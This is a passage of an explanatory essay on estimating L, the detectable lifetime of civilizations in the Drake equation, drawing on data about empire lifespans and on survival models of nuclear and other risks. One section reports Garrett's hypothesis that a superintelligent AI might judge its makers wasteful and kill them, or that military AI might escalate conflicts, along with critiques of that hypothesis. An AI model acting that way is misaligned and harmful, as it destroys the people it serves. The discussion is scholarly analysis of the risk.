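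The error is much smaller if the broadcasters are the long-lived half. Multiplying the averages still gives 250,025, while the true figure is 500,000. In general, this mistake can make N too low by a factor of at most $1/f_c$, because the combined lifetimes of the detectable civilizations cannot exceed the total for all civilizations. It can make N too high by any factor.

Nobody knows whether longer-lived civilizations are easier or harder to detect. They would tend to be silent if von Hoerner was right that safe societies lose their curiosity, but conspicuous if Walters and colleagues are right that long-lived civilizations are more likely to colonize.

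Carrigan also warns that some of the factors may not be independent. He treats the equation as a guide to what matters in a search, and gives each kind of technosignature its own lifetime. This avoids the error as long as one also estimates separately how many civilizations produce each kind. Suppose the silent civilizations in the example give off detectable waste heat for their whole million years, and the broadcasters give off too little to detect. A radio search should then use an average of 50 detectable years per civilization, and a search for waste heat should use 500,000.

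### Objections from anthropology and history

In Vakoch's edited volume, the historian Steven Dick points out that $f_c$ and L are clearly matters for social science. The Green Bank meeting included a specialist on dolphin communication but no social scientist. At a 1971 conference in the Soviet Union, two anthropologists and a historian debated the evolution of technical civilizations with natural scientists but reached no conclusions. At a NASA workshop a few years later, a panel that included the anthropologist Bernard Campbell estimated a 1 in 100 chance that a planet with life would produce intelligence and technology.

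One difficulty is that historians use "civilization" for societies such as Babylon or Rome. The lifespans of those societies are a separate subject, because technology can outlast the society that used it. Gertz notes that after the Babylonian Empire fell, people still kept cattle, made pottery and shot arrows. A species can also pass its skills to a successor species, as *Homo erectus* presumably did with toolmaking. Radio could likewise survive the fall of every state that now uses it, or disappear while those states continue.

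The anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2005), in *"L" on Earth*, asks whether Earth's past civilizations are evidence about L at all, or only "rhetorical exemplars" that writers choose to support what they already believe about SETI's chances. She thinks the recurring patterns of emergence and collapse that archaeologists are finding may have some value, but adds that a communicating civilization could be so different from any on Earth that the comparison would be irrelevant. Some people expect extraterrestrial intelligence to reside in machines, which has tended to raise estimates of L. Denning suspects these estimates also depend on untested ideas about why human civilizations fail.

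In a paper the following year, she examines the assumption that societies progress along a single path. An early example comes from the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who took dark spots on Jupiter for clouds of water. In a 1698 book, he reasoned that clouds meant rain, and that rain meant plants, animals and eventually rational beings, who would naturally build houses, farm, fight wars and study astronomy.

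Denning's modern example is an estimate by Guillermo Lemarchand, who used the idea of a "technological adolescence", the period when a species can destroy itself but has not yet learned to avoid doing so. He projected trends in population, war and the spread of democracy, and concluded that humanity could leave this stage some time after 2050. Assuming that we are typical, he estimated that the average L is at least about 150 to 200 years.

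Denning calls this work fascinating but objects to several of its premises. Adolescence is a metaphor from human biology. Humanity developed nuclear weapons and powerful radio transmitters at about the same time, but other species might not. Even if every species passed through such a stage, there is no reason to expect it to last the same number of Earth years for beings with different lifespans.

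Denning also finds no general trend towards complex technology in the human record. Durable tools flourished only tens of thousands of years after our species appeared, probably because the climate worsened and people began to live in larger groups. Other people with the same abilities continued to hunt and gather with simple tools, in many places until outside political pressure forced them to change. She cites an analysis that describes civilization as a last resort, which people adopted when drier conditions ended a way of life they preferred.

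The anthropologist Campbell took a different view, describing technology as "adaptive, cumulative and generally progressive". The variety among human societies also matters less for $f_c$ than it might seem, because a planet becomes detectable as soon as one of its societies builds powerful transmitters. However, all human societies belong to one species on one planet, so they cannot show how often other intelligent species build such transmitters.

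Comparisons with human history also tend to draw on Western history. Denning describes the familiar story running from Mesopotamia through Greece and Rome to the Renaissance and modern science, and notes that historians now criticize it for leaving out much of humanity. Finney found a similar bias among the SETI scientists he worked with. They argued that we could learn from a one-way message because medieval Europeans had learned from the ancient Greeks. But the Europeans had help from Arab scholars who had already translated and studied the texts. Finney thought the long struggle to decipher Maya hieroglyphs was a better comparison. In the early 1990s, a NASA advisory group made up mostly of historians, including Finney and Dick, recommended using such analogies as rough guides, not precise predictors.

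Denning doubts that putting a number on L is worthwhile. She prefers an account in words of how population growth, war and the spread of technology affect one another, because fitting a curve to past data does not show what caused the trend. Without knowing the causes, we cannot tell whether a trend will continue on Earth, let alone apply on other planets. This is a strong objection to precise estimates, but we still need to know roughly whether L is closer to a hundred years or a million, and a description without numbers may not be enough for that.

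### Whether to abandon the equation

Gertz would abandon the equation. He thinks its first term, the rate at which stars form today, is a poor guide to how many civilizations exist now. He replaces that rate with the number of spots on the sky that a telescope can point at, since a signal might come from a probe, a ship or another galaxy. He drops $f_p$ because nearly all stars have planets.

Gertz then widens $n_e$ to include moons, comets and anywhere else life might begin, which gives an enormous number of sites in each planetary system. Life must therefore begin in almost every system or in almost none. He assumes it begins in almost every system, because SETI would otherwise be pointless. He merges intelligence and longevity into a single remaining factor, $f_d$, the probability of detecting a civilization each time a telescope points at a new patch of sky.

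This criticism is partly fair. Civilizations that arise today probably orbit stars that formed billions of years ago, so the present rate of star formation is at best a stand-in for the rate that matters. But the hope that SETI will succeed is not evidence that life is common. Replacing L with $f_d$ also doesn't remove the need to know how long civilizations stay detectable. If they stayed detectable for ten times as long, a telescope would generally be more likely to find one in any given patch of sky.

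Gertz admits that $f_d$ cannot be calculated either, and that it correlates only loosely with the number of civilizations. He mainly objects that an equation nobody can solve has become almost sacred. Drake's car number plate stood for "N equals L", which Gertz sees as summing up the equation's futility, because he thinks we can learn L only by asking another civilization. He grants that the equation was extremely useful to the first SETI researchers, but believes it now mostly "tends to hinder fresh thinking".

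Defenders of the equation usually say that it organizes what we do not know. The Center for Astrophysics' *Prospects for Life in the Galaxy* describes it as a way of compressing a large amount of "knowledge (or ignorance!)" into a small space. This defence is reasonable as long as people state what each factor includes. Writing $f_c$ and L separately lets readers notice that the two may be correlated and work out the size of the resulting error, whereas a single factor such as $f_d$ would hide the possible correlation.

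For planning a search, however, $f_d$ has an advantage because astronomers can set limits on it directly. Gertz calculates that the Allen Telescope Array, a group of radio dishes in California, could cover the whole sky in 14,000 pointings. At ten minutes each, this would take 97 days. Finding nothing would show that detectable signals are rare at that sensitivity and those frequencies. Estimating the number of civilizations, or how long they last, from that result would require the factors that Gertz removed.

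## Lifespans of past states and empires

Hundreds of states and empires on Earth have ended, and several researchers have measured how long they lasted, hoping to replace guesses at L with data. The average lifespans they found range from about 220 to 420 years. These are reasonable estimates of how long governments last, but a society can keep its technology after its government falls.

### Shermer's 420 years

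In *Why ET Hasn’t Called* (2002), the science writer Michael Shermer found the disagreement about L perplexing because he thought it was the one factor for which history offers "copious empirical data". He took 60 civilizations from a chronology and counted the years from each one's beginning to its "demise or the present". Shermer's *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?* credits the chronology to the historian David Koeller. The list includes Babylonia, eight dynasties of Egypt, the Roman Republic, the Roman Empire, nine dynasties and two republics of China, and six modern states of Europe and America.

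The 60 civilizations lasted 25,234 years in total, an average of 420.6 years. The 28 that arose after the fall of Rome averaged only 304.5 years, and Shermer concluded that L shrinks as societies become more modern and technological. At the production rate in Zubrin's ordinary calculation, 0.008 civilizations a year, these averages give an N of 3.36 and 2.44, compared with Zubrin's 400.

The apparent decline comes partly from counting surviving civilizations as though they ended in 2002. The United States, for example, gets a lifespan of 226 years however long it eventually lasts. If the yearly risk of ending is constant, the average lifespan should be estimated by dividing the total years by the number of endings, not the number of civilizations. Suppose eight of the 28 later civilizations still existed. Dividing their combined 8,526 years by 20 endings would raise the average from 304.5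 years to 426. The 32 earlier civilizations averaged about 522 years, so this correction alone would remove more than half of the decline.

The result also depends on where one civilization stops and the next begins. Treating ancient Egypt as a single civilization would replace eight short lifespans with one of about 3,000 years.

### Whether empires age

In 2011, Samuel Arbesman examined how an empire's risk of ending changes with age. He used dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. According to *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025), Arbesman found that their lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution with an average of about 220 years.

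An exponential curve means that the hazard rate is constant, so an empire's risk of ending in a given year does not depend on its age. With an average lifespan of 220 years, about 0.45% of surviving empires end each year. Whether an empire is new or already 500 years old, it has a 63% chance of lasting another century and will last another 220 years on average. About one empire in ten reaches 500 years, and one in a hundred reaches 1,000.

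An old empire is about as likely to collapse as a new one, which seems odd at first. Ciliberti mentions an explanation from evolutionary biology, the Red Queen effect. An empire may get better at surviving, but its rivals improve too, so it never becomes any safer.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used a larger sample and found instead that the risk of ending rises steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levels off. Their main sample was 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, according to the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). They found the same pattern in 291 societies from Seshat, a historical databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. The pattern also persisted when they left out dynasties, which often end in a quarrel over succession. Because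 historians disagree about dates, they used both early and late estimates for each state's beginning and end. The end of the Byzantine Empire, for instance, could be dated to 1453, to 1204, or even to its losses of territory in the seventh century.

The table compares the two patterns, using invented numbers that give an average lifespan of 300 years in both. In the first, the yearly risk is always 0.33%. In the second, it climbs from 0.1% to 0.43% over 200 years and stays there.

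| Age of the state | Chance of lasting another century, constant risk | Chance of lasting another century, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| New | 72% | 83% |
| 100 years | 72% | 71% |
| 200 years or more | 72% | 65% |

This ageing is mild compared with that of humans. An adult human's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), and keeps doubling into old age. In the table's second example, a state's risk of ending rises about fourfold over two centuries and then levels off, so 2% of states still reach 1,000 years.

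Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity, among other things, could wear a state down over two centuries. There is some separate archaeological support for this. The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE, an average of 195 years apart. Before each collapse, their populations took longer to recover from droughts and other shocks, as systems often do when they are losing resilience.

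Ciliberti's study of 168 empires, published two years after the paper by Scheffer and colleagues, reached the same conclusion as Arbesman. He counted as an empire any state that ruled over at least one other state. The average lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the 207 predicted by an exponential curve with that average. He found no significant difference between the observed survival curve and the exponential one, using a standard test based on the largest gap between them.

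The smaller samples may not be large enough to detect mild ageing. In the table's example, the two survival curves never differ by more than 12 percentage points. With Arbesman's 41 empires, a gap is significant in this test only if it exceeds about 21 points, so the test would probably have missed a difference of this size. With Ciliberti's 168, the threshold is about 10 points, so his test is borderline. He also took the average for his curve from the same data, which makes a good fit more likely.

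The larger dataset, described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), probably omits many states that fell apart soon after they began, because of two rules that Kemp and a colleague used to select cases. They required institutions that could function without relying on a ruler's charisma, and they left out cases with very uncertain dates. Historians may never have heard of other short-lived states. These omissions would make young states look safer than they were, so risk would seem to rise with age. The dataset does contain some very short-lived states, so this may explain only part of the pattern.

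Other studies also disagree about whether a civilization's risk of ending rises with age. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, found that it did among civilizations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE, but *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* reports constant risk in an earlier list by Kemp. Kemp also mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which would mean that risk eventually falls with age. The largest samples seem to fit a mild rise in risk with age best, but the question is far from settled.

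Under either constant or rising risk, there would be almost none of the extremely long-lived civilizations that, though a small minority, dominated Sagan's and Drake's estimates for the Drake equation. At a constant risk with an average lifespan of 300 years, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 3 in a thousand trillion. Ciliberti's average drops only from 298 to 277 years when he removes every empire that lasted more than 1,500 years. These results would be strong evidence for a small L if L measured the same thing as these lifespans. Even then, the record covers only about 5,000 years, so it could not contain a state that lasted longer.

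### What ends when a state ends

Nearly all of Shermer's 60 civilizations ended before anyone had built a radio, so they cannot show how long a civilization stays detectable, as readers of his column soon objected. One reader added that there is no reason to limit L to a single civilization, because later ones would also know how to use radio.

Shermer's best defence is that he was measuring how long complex societies last. Radio requires factories, power stations and schools, which require a large, organized society. If such societies regularly collapse after a few centuries, radio might be lost too. He suggested that people evolved to live in groups of 100 to 200 and may not be well equipped to survive for long in large populations.

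Most endings in these datasets are much less drastic than that. Kemp's MOROS dataset, which expands the one Scheffer and colleagues used, dates a state's end by a significant change in its "form, function, and/or sovereignty". This can be a complete collapse, but also a coup, a new dynasty or a change like Rome's from republic to empire, which left its roads and aqueducts intact. Many other states end because a neighbour absorbs them. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* attributes only 30% of the endings in its computer model of Old World history to internal collapse, and the rest to annexation by growing states.

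In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years. Lifespans range from four years for China's Later Han dynasty of the tenth century to more than 1,000 for the Byzantine Empire. Kemp distinguishes the end of a state from societal collapse, in which government, the economy and population decline together, quickly and for a long time. Most states ended without such a collapse. About ten million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Inca Empire, nearly five centuries after the Spanish conquest.

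Even a severe collapse affects some places more than others. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360 CE, in a prosperous town that used coins. By 60, she would have been living in a country without large towns, currency or Roman officials. An aristocrat in southern France over the same years would have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes.

Some collapses destroyed knowledge. Mycenaean Greece lost its government, monumental building and writing after about 1200 BCE. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people on the Mississippi, lost half its population within 50 years, and people later abandoned the whole surrounding region. Nobody rebuilt the city, and the area's Native American peoples have no stories about it. These are the cases that bear on L, but average lifespans also include states that ended in coups or conquests.

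The century since people began using radio provides a more direct test. The German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires, the Third Reich and the Soviet Union all ended in that time without stopping the world's radio transmissions. If the 205 states Kemp counts today ended at the premodern rate, one would disappear about every 19 months, but Earth could stay detectable throughout.

### A society with no neighbours

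Past societies often recovered lost knowledge because another society still had it. The Greeks eventually learned to write again by adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians. Vakoch notes that Arab scholars passed Greek texts on to medieval Europe largely from Spain and Sicily, which had escaped the collapse in which Western Europe lost its own copies. A society that covers a whole planet has nobody outside it to keep copies or send teachers.

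The world has also become less divided. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera calculated an "effective number" of separate states, which gives large ones more weight. Measured by area, this number has fallen from nearly a million to 24 over 5,000 years. If the trend continued, there would be a single world state around the year 4000.

Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be more widespread and much worse than past ones. In Wismayer's profile *Humanity’s Endgame*, he describes today's world as a single "Global Goliath", his term for a society built on domination. A crisis in one great power could set off others, and he cites the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 as examples of how quickly shocks now spread. Wheat, rice and maize alone supply about two thirds of humanity's food energy. More than half of all people live in cities, which past collapses hit hardest.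 In the past, people could often leave a failing state and farm elsewhere, but states now claim almost all habitable land, and some have nuclear weapons.

Size does not seem to have protected empires either. Those larger than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average, less than half as long as states in general. In the computer model, the largest empires had no rival strong enough to conquer them, and all eventually collapsed from within.

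The end of the Late Bronze Age is the closest historical parallel to a global collapse. Egypt, Mycenaean Greece, Babylonia and their neighbours depended on one another for trade, and within a century of about 1200 BCE the whole network had broken down. This supports Kemp's argument that connected societies can fail together. But Egypt and Assyria survived in a weaker form, and societies in China and the Americas were too far away to be affected.

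There are also good reasons to expect a global society to be harder to destroy. It cannot be annexed, the most common ending in the model. Libraries, engineers and factories exist on every inhabited continent, so a technique has to disappear from all of them before humanity loses it. Mycenaean writing was fragile partly because only a few palace scribes used it. The shocks Kemp cites spread around the world in months, but neither took away any country's ability to make electricity or use radio. Other regions can also send food, medicine and expertise to one in trouble.

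Suppose a planet has ten regions. In each, a technological society lasts 300 years on average, and a new one replaces it after a gap of about 33 years. If these societies rise and fall independently, all ten regions lack one at the same time only about every 33 billion years. If the average lifespan is halved to 150 years, this still happens only about every 80 million years.

Now suppose that a shared disaster, such as a nuclear war, also brings down all ten regions about once every 10,000 years. The planet then stops transmitting about that often, whether its states usually last 150 years or 300. L depends on how often such disasters happen and whether people rebuild afterwards. The lifespans of individual states are almost useless for estimating the frequency of these disasters, because no collapse in recorded history has affected the whole planet.

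History is more useful for studying how societies rebuild. The Pueblo societies recovered several times within a couple of centuries, and China repeatedly reunified after its dynasties fell, but Cahokia never recovered. A survey of many such cases could estimate how often a collapse destroys important techniques, how long people take to recover them, and whether they need outside help. MOROS can't yet be used to answer these questions because it records when states ended but not what people lost. Kemp lists separating "genuine cases of collapse from simple elite replacement" as a next step for the dataset.

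## Survival models built from catastrophe risks

If planet-wide disasters decide how long a civilization stays detectable, one way to estimate L is to work out how likely such disasters are each year. The method comes from survival analysis, the statistics that doctors and insurers use to study lifespans. Write λ(t) for the hazard rate of a civilization that has already lasted t years. The survival function, its chance of lasting beyond t, is then

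$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from year 0 to year t. If the hazard is constant, S(t) is $e^{-\lambda t}$, the mean lifetime is 1/λ, and half of all civilizations have ended by the median lifetime, 0.693/λ. At a hazard of 0.4% a year, the mean is 250 years and the median is 173. The Drake equation uses the mean, which can be much further from the median if the hazard changes over time or differs between civilizations.

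### Natural risks and the human record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the natural risk of extinction from how long humanity has survived, rather than by adding up known dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, because such a list may be incomplete. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. A species would have a 10% chance of lasting that long if its yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 87,000, and less than a one-in-a-million chance if it were 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

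These bounds could be too low, because only a species that survived long enough to develop science can study its own record, and that record would look good even if the risk were high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of such research. If that ability arises by chance at a constant yearly rate, correcting for the bias raises their bounds by less than a factor of two, however low that rate is. This is because, when extinction risk is high, the few species that develop science do so unusually early. If extinction usually comes within about 1,000 years and science usually takes a million, the rare species that develops science will typically have taken about 1,000 years, so its record will be much shorter than humanity's 200,000 years.

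The bounds fail if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every species that studies its past will then find that it has survived at least that long, whatever the extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years (they give one in 200 million). If a species could be that lucky in surviving, it could also be lucky enough to develop science early, and it would be overconfident to call an early start even less likely. Archaeology suggests the timing can vary a good deal. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

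The fates of other species are less affected by this bias, and they fit the bounds. Species in the human family typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids more than 5 kilometres wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

If natural extinction were the only danger, L would therefore probably be at least 87,000 years. But a disaster can make a civilization undetectable without wiping out its species. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe can cause extinction only if it kills virtually everyone in every environment where people live. One estimate is that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur once every 17,000 years. Our ancestors survived the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years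 ago, but they had no power grid or world trade. We can infer little from their survival about how often an eruption would end the detectability of a society that depends on both.

The bounds also do not cover dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound.

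### A nuclear hazard from seven close calls

Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, turned the history of nuclear close calls into an estimate of L. He counted incidents between 1945 and 2020 in which nuclear forces went on heightened alert, warning systems reported a false attack, or a leader made an explicit nuclear threat during a crisis. Eight met his standards of documentation:

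- threats during the Korean War
- the Suez Crisis
- the Cuban Missile Crisis
- the Yom Kippur War
- a 1979 false alarm at NORAD, the North American air defence command, caused by a training tape
- a false alarm from a Soviet satellite in 1983, known as the Petrov incident after the officer who dismissed it
- Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders may have taken for preparations to attack
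- a Norwegian research rocket that set off a Russian alert in 1995

The first seven fall within the Cold War, which he dates from 1950 to 1991. Governments keep some incidents secret, so he divides the count N by α, the fraction of incidents that the public record captures. He then multiplies by p, the chance that an incident escalates to a full nuclear exchange. Over T years, the hazard is

$$\lambda = \frac{N}{\alpha T} \times p$$

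In his moderate scenario, α is one half, so the seven recorded incidents imply 14 actual incidents in 41 years, or about one every three years. Each has a 1.1% chance of escalating, which gives a hazard of about 0.38% a year. The last column of the table gives the mean, 1/λ, which is not among his figures.

| Scenario | Incidents recorded (α) | Chance of escalation (p) | Hazard per year | Median survival, years | Mean survival, years |
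|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 60% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 609 | 880 |
| Moderate | 50% | 1.1% | 0.38% | 184 | 270 |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 3% | 1.55% | 45 | 64 |

Alfano stresses that these results follow from his assumptions and that the data contribute little. All three scenarios use the same seven incidents, yet their hazards differ by a factor of 14, mostly because of p, which nobody can observe. The absence of a nuclear war favours the optimistic scenario over the pessimistic one by less than two to one, because the chance of getting through 41 years without a war is 95% in the first and 53% in the second. When he let α and p vary across their plausible ranges in the moderate scenario, the median became 161 years, with a 90% range from 11 to 2,181.

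Using a single p for every incident also hides a large disagreement about how dangerous the Cuban Missile Crisis was. If it had a one in three chance of escalating, it alone contributed an average risk of 0.8% a year over the Cold War, more than twice the moderate scenario's total. Kennedy may have overestimated the danger, but the probability chosen for this crisis affects the total more than the other six incidents combined. Treating the incidents as independent is also doubtful, because three of them came within about four years, during a period of high tension between the superpowers.

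These survival times assume that the risk stays at its Cold War level indefinitely. Only one incident on the list has happened since 1991, and Alfano assumes that the hazard has fallen to an average of 29% of its earlier level. In the moderate scenario, this reduction would raise the median survival time from 184 years to about 640.

The figures also assume that every full nuclear exchange makes the planet undetectable. Alfano thinks this assumption is defensible for a severe war, because smoke in the atmosphere could ruin harvests and collapse industry worldwide, but he admits that the evidence is limited. If only half of such wars had this effect, the survival times would double, and if one in ten did, the moderate median would be about 1,800 years. Survivors might also rebuild, which would add to L.

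The result applies to other planets only if their inhabitants have rival powers, weapons ready to launch within minutes, unreliable warning systems and a few people with the authority to fire. Their weapons would also have to resemble ours. Alfano expects some similarity because the physics and industry behind powerful radio transmitters also make weapons of mass destruction possible. On Earth, the two arrived about 50 years apart. Even so, he regards the model as a set of scenarios, not a measurement of L.

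### Artificial intelligence as a cause of short lifetimes

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes a shorter limit, arguing that AI typically ends civilizations 100 to 200 years after they become detectable. He bases this on how fast two technologies develop, not on a hazard rate. Artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than its makers, might arrive within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. A civilization would therefore face the dangers of AI while all its members still lived on one planet.

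Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilization. Rival states might hand military decisions to AI, and a conflict could then escalate into nuclear war faster than anyone intended. Or a superintelligence might come to see its makers as a waste of energy and space, and kill them with something like an engineered virus. He assumes that 0.01 civilizations arise each year, a rate he calls optimistic, so an L of 100 to 200 years gives an N of 1 to 2.

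That is consistent with the failure of searches so far, but the consistency is only weak evidence that AI is the cause. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) observe in *The Great Filter* that other dangers that civilizations create for themselves could give much the same result.

A stronger objection is that a superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist, and its technology could keep the planet detectable. The economist Robin Hanson remarked that the disaster that explains why we see no other civilizations can't be a hostile superintelligence, "because that should be visible". Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, expanded on this remark, arguing that if civilizations like ours were common and usually lost control to AI, we should see the machines spreading through space, or they should already have destroyed us. So the more confident someone is that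 most civilizations die after reaching our stage, the less they should blame AI. Lewis adds that AI could still be very dangerous to us, because civilizations might be extremely rare and most of them might be destroyed by their AI.

Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) makes the same objection to Garrett's paper. The lifetime of 100 to 200 years might apply to biological civilizations, but the machines that replaced them should be noticeable too. Wilman and colleagues also call the implications for SETI "less clear-cut" than the danger to humanity, because whether a superintelligence would threaten itself is more speculative.

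Garrett acknowledges that machines would be well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy. He takes the absence of visible galactic civilizations as a further sign that something stops civilizations early. His estimate of L holds only if the same thing also stops the machines. A nuclear war might do that, but a virus that killed only their makers would not.

As in Drake's estimates, a few exceptions would change the average. If one machine society in 100 remained detectable for a million years, that would add 10,000 years to L.

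Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, offers a different explanation, in which the machines survive but we cannot recognise their technology. He assumes that technology grows exponentially, and that we can detect it only between a lower level $K_{min}$ and an upper level $K_{max}$. If α now stands for the growth rate, the detectable period is

$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{K_{max}}{K_{min}}\right)$$

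Garrett sets the upper level at a million times the lower one. That is about 20 doublings, so a civilization is detectable for about 20 times its technology's doubling time. It would be detectable for 2,000 years if its technology doubles every 100 years, 100 years if it doubles every 5 years, and 20 years if it doubles every year. Searches would therefore mostly find civilizations whose technology grows slowly.

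In this model, L can be very short even if civilizations last for billions of years. The upper limit is the model's weak point, because a society with technology a million times better than ours would still give off waste heat, and Garrett himself recommends looking for it.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that whatever stops civilizations must act before they build self-sustaining industry in space. After that point, spreading would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy and could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years. Since nobody has found such probes here, he infers that no old civilization within reach ever built such industry. But he also expects the probes to be small and quiet, which weakens the inference because quieter probes are easier to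 miss.

### When the danger declines

Alfano calculates that N would fall by a factor of about 6,200 if L were 161 years instead of a million. He adds that this holds only if civilizations that survive their nuclear period do not last much longer. Many of them will last much longer if the hazard falls fast enough.

Suppose that the hazard starts at 0.4% a year and shrinks by 1% of its value each year. It is 0.396% in the second year and about 0.15% after a century. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then finite:

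$$\frac{0.004}{0.01} = 0.4 \qquad\text{so}\qquad S(\infty) = e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$$

In this example, about 67% of civilizations survive indefinitely. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) expresses the same idea in "years at risk". Here there are 100, so the total risk over the entire future equals the risk from 100 years at the starting hazard.

| How the hazard changes from 0.4% a year | Cumulative hazard | Share that survives indefinitely |
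|---|---|---|
| stays constant | unlimited | 0 |
| shrinks by 0.1% a year | 4 | 2% |
| shrinks by 0.4% a year | 1 | 37% |
| shrinks by 1% a year | 0.4 | 67% |
| shrinks by 2% a year | 0.2 | 82% |

A single civilization in its first century could not tell from its own survival whether its hazard was constant or shrinking by 1% a year. With a constant hazard, 67% of civilizations survive 100 years, compared with 78% when the hazard shrinks. After 5,000 years, about two in a billion survive under the constant hazard, compared with 67% under the shrinking one.

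Statisticians sometimes call the group that never fails the "cure fraction", according to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021). Grinspoon's immortals are a cure fraction, and Sagan's two outcomes imply a hazard that is high for a century and then nearly disappears. In practice, even these civilizations eventually end from some other cause. If 67% of civilizations escape their own dangers but still face a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, L is about 580,000 years. If the initial hazard never falls, L is 250 years.

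A hazard can also fall too slowly for any civilization to last forever. Eubanks shows that some civilizations will survive indefinitely if the hazard in year n falls even slightly faster than 1/n. If it falls exactly as 1/n, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of survival slowly falls to zero.

A civilization can make its hazard fall by spreading out. Eubanks imagines someone storing data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year. If the owner replaces the failed drives and adds one more every year, the data has a 29% chance of lasting forever. Garrett recommends settling other planets for similar reasons. As with the regions of a single planet, a shared disaster undoes the benefit, because any constant yearly chance of losing every copy at once brings the chance of lasting forever back to zero. A war between the settlements or a hostile AI able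 to travel between them would be such a disaster.

Nuclear risk may have fallen since the Cold War, but other dangers can take its place. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* warns that engineered organisms could spread disaster worldwide at low cost and without heavy industry. Suppose that a new dangerous technology appears every century, and that the risk from each follows the pattern above, starting at 0.4% a year and shrinking by 1% a year. Each is survivable on its own, with a cumulative hazard of 0.4. Together, however, their total hazard settles at an average of about 0.4% a year, which brings L back to a few hundred years. A long L therefore requires that dangerous inventions stop appearing or that societies get better at handling each new one.

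### When some civilizations are safer than others

Civilizations probably do not all face the same hazard, and if hazards differ, the safest few can largely determine L, as Drake's rare long-lived civilizations did. In this invented example, each group has a constant hazard.

| Share of civilizations | Hazard per year | Mean lifetime, years | Contribution to L, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 100 | 90 |
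| 9% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

L is about 10,200 years, and the safest 1% of civilizations contribute 98% of it. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.91% a year, which would suggest a lifetime of only 110 years.

The average hazard among survivors falls over time because the high-risk civilizations disappear first, even though no civilization becomes safer. In the example, it drops from 0.91% to 0.16% per year over the first 500 years. Evidence that older civilizations die less often would therefore not show that civilizations learn to manage their risks. A short record is also weak evidence of which group a civilization belongs to. One that has lasted 80 years has about a 2% chance of being in the safest group, up from 1% at the start.

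Similarly, the mean lifetime in Alfano's moderate scenario would be about 810 years, five times his median of 161, if the spread in its hazards described real differences between civilizations. But the spread describes our uncertainty about one planet, and, as with Drake's poll of his audiences, uncertainty about a value is not evidence that it varies from planet to planet.

### Risk records kept by survivors

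Anyone who compiles a list of near-disasters belongs to a civilization that survived them. The most dangerous crises would be missing from the list because they left nobody to record them. Alfano warns that this effect, known as the anthropic shadow, makes both his list of incidents and his estimates of escalation too optimistic.

The size of the effect depends on how dangerous each crisis was. If every escalation removed all observers, crises with a chance p of escalating would appear in survivors' records 1 − p times as often as they happen. With the 3% chance in Alfano's pessimistic scenario, the list would be 3% too short, a much smaller effect than his allowance for secrecy. But if some crises had a 50% chance of escalating, half of them would be missing. The bias therefore matters mainly for crises as dangerous as Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis was.

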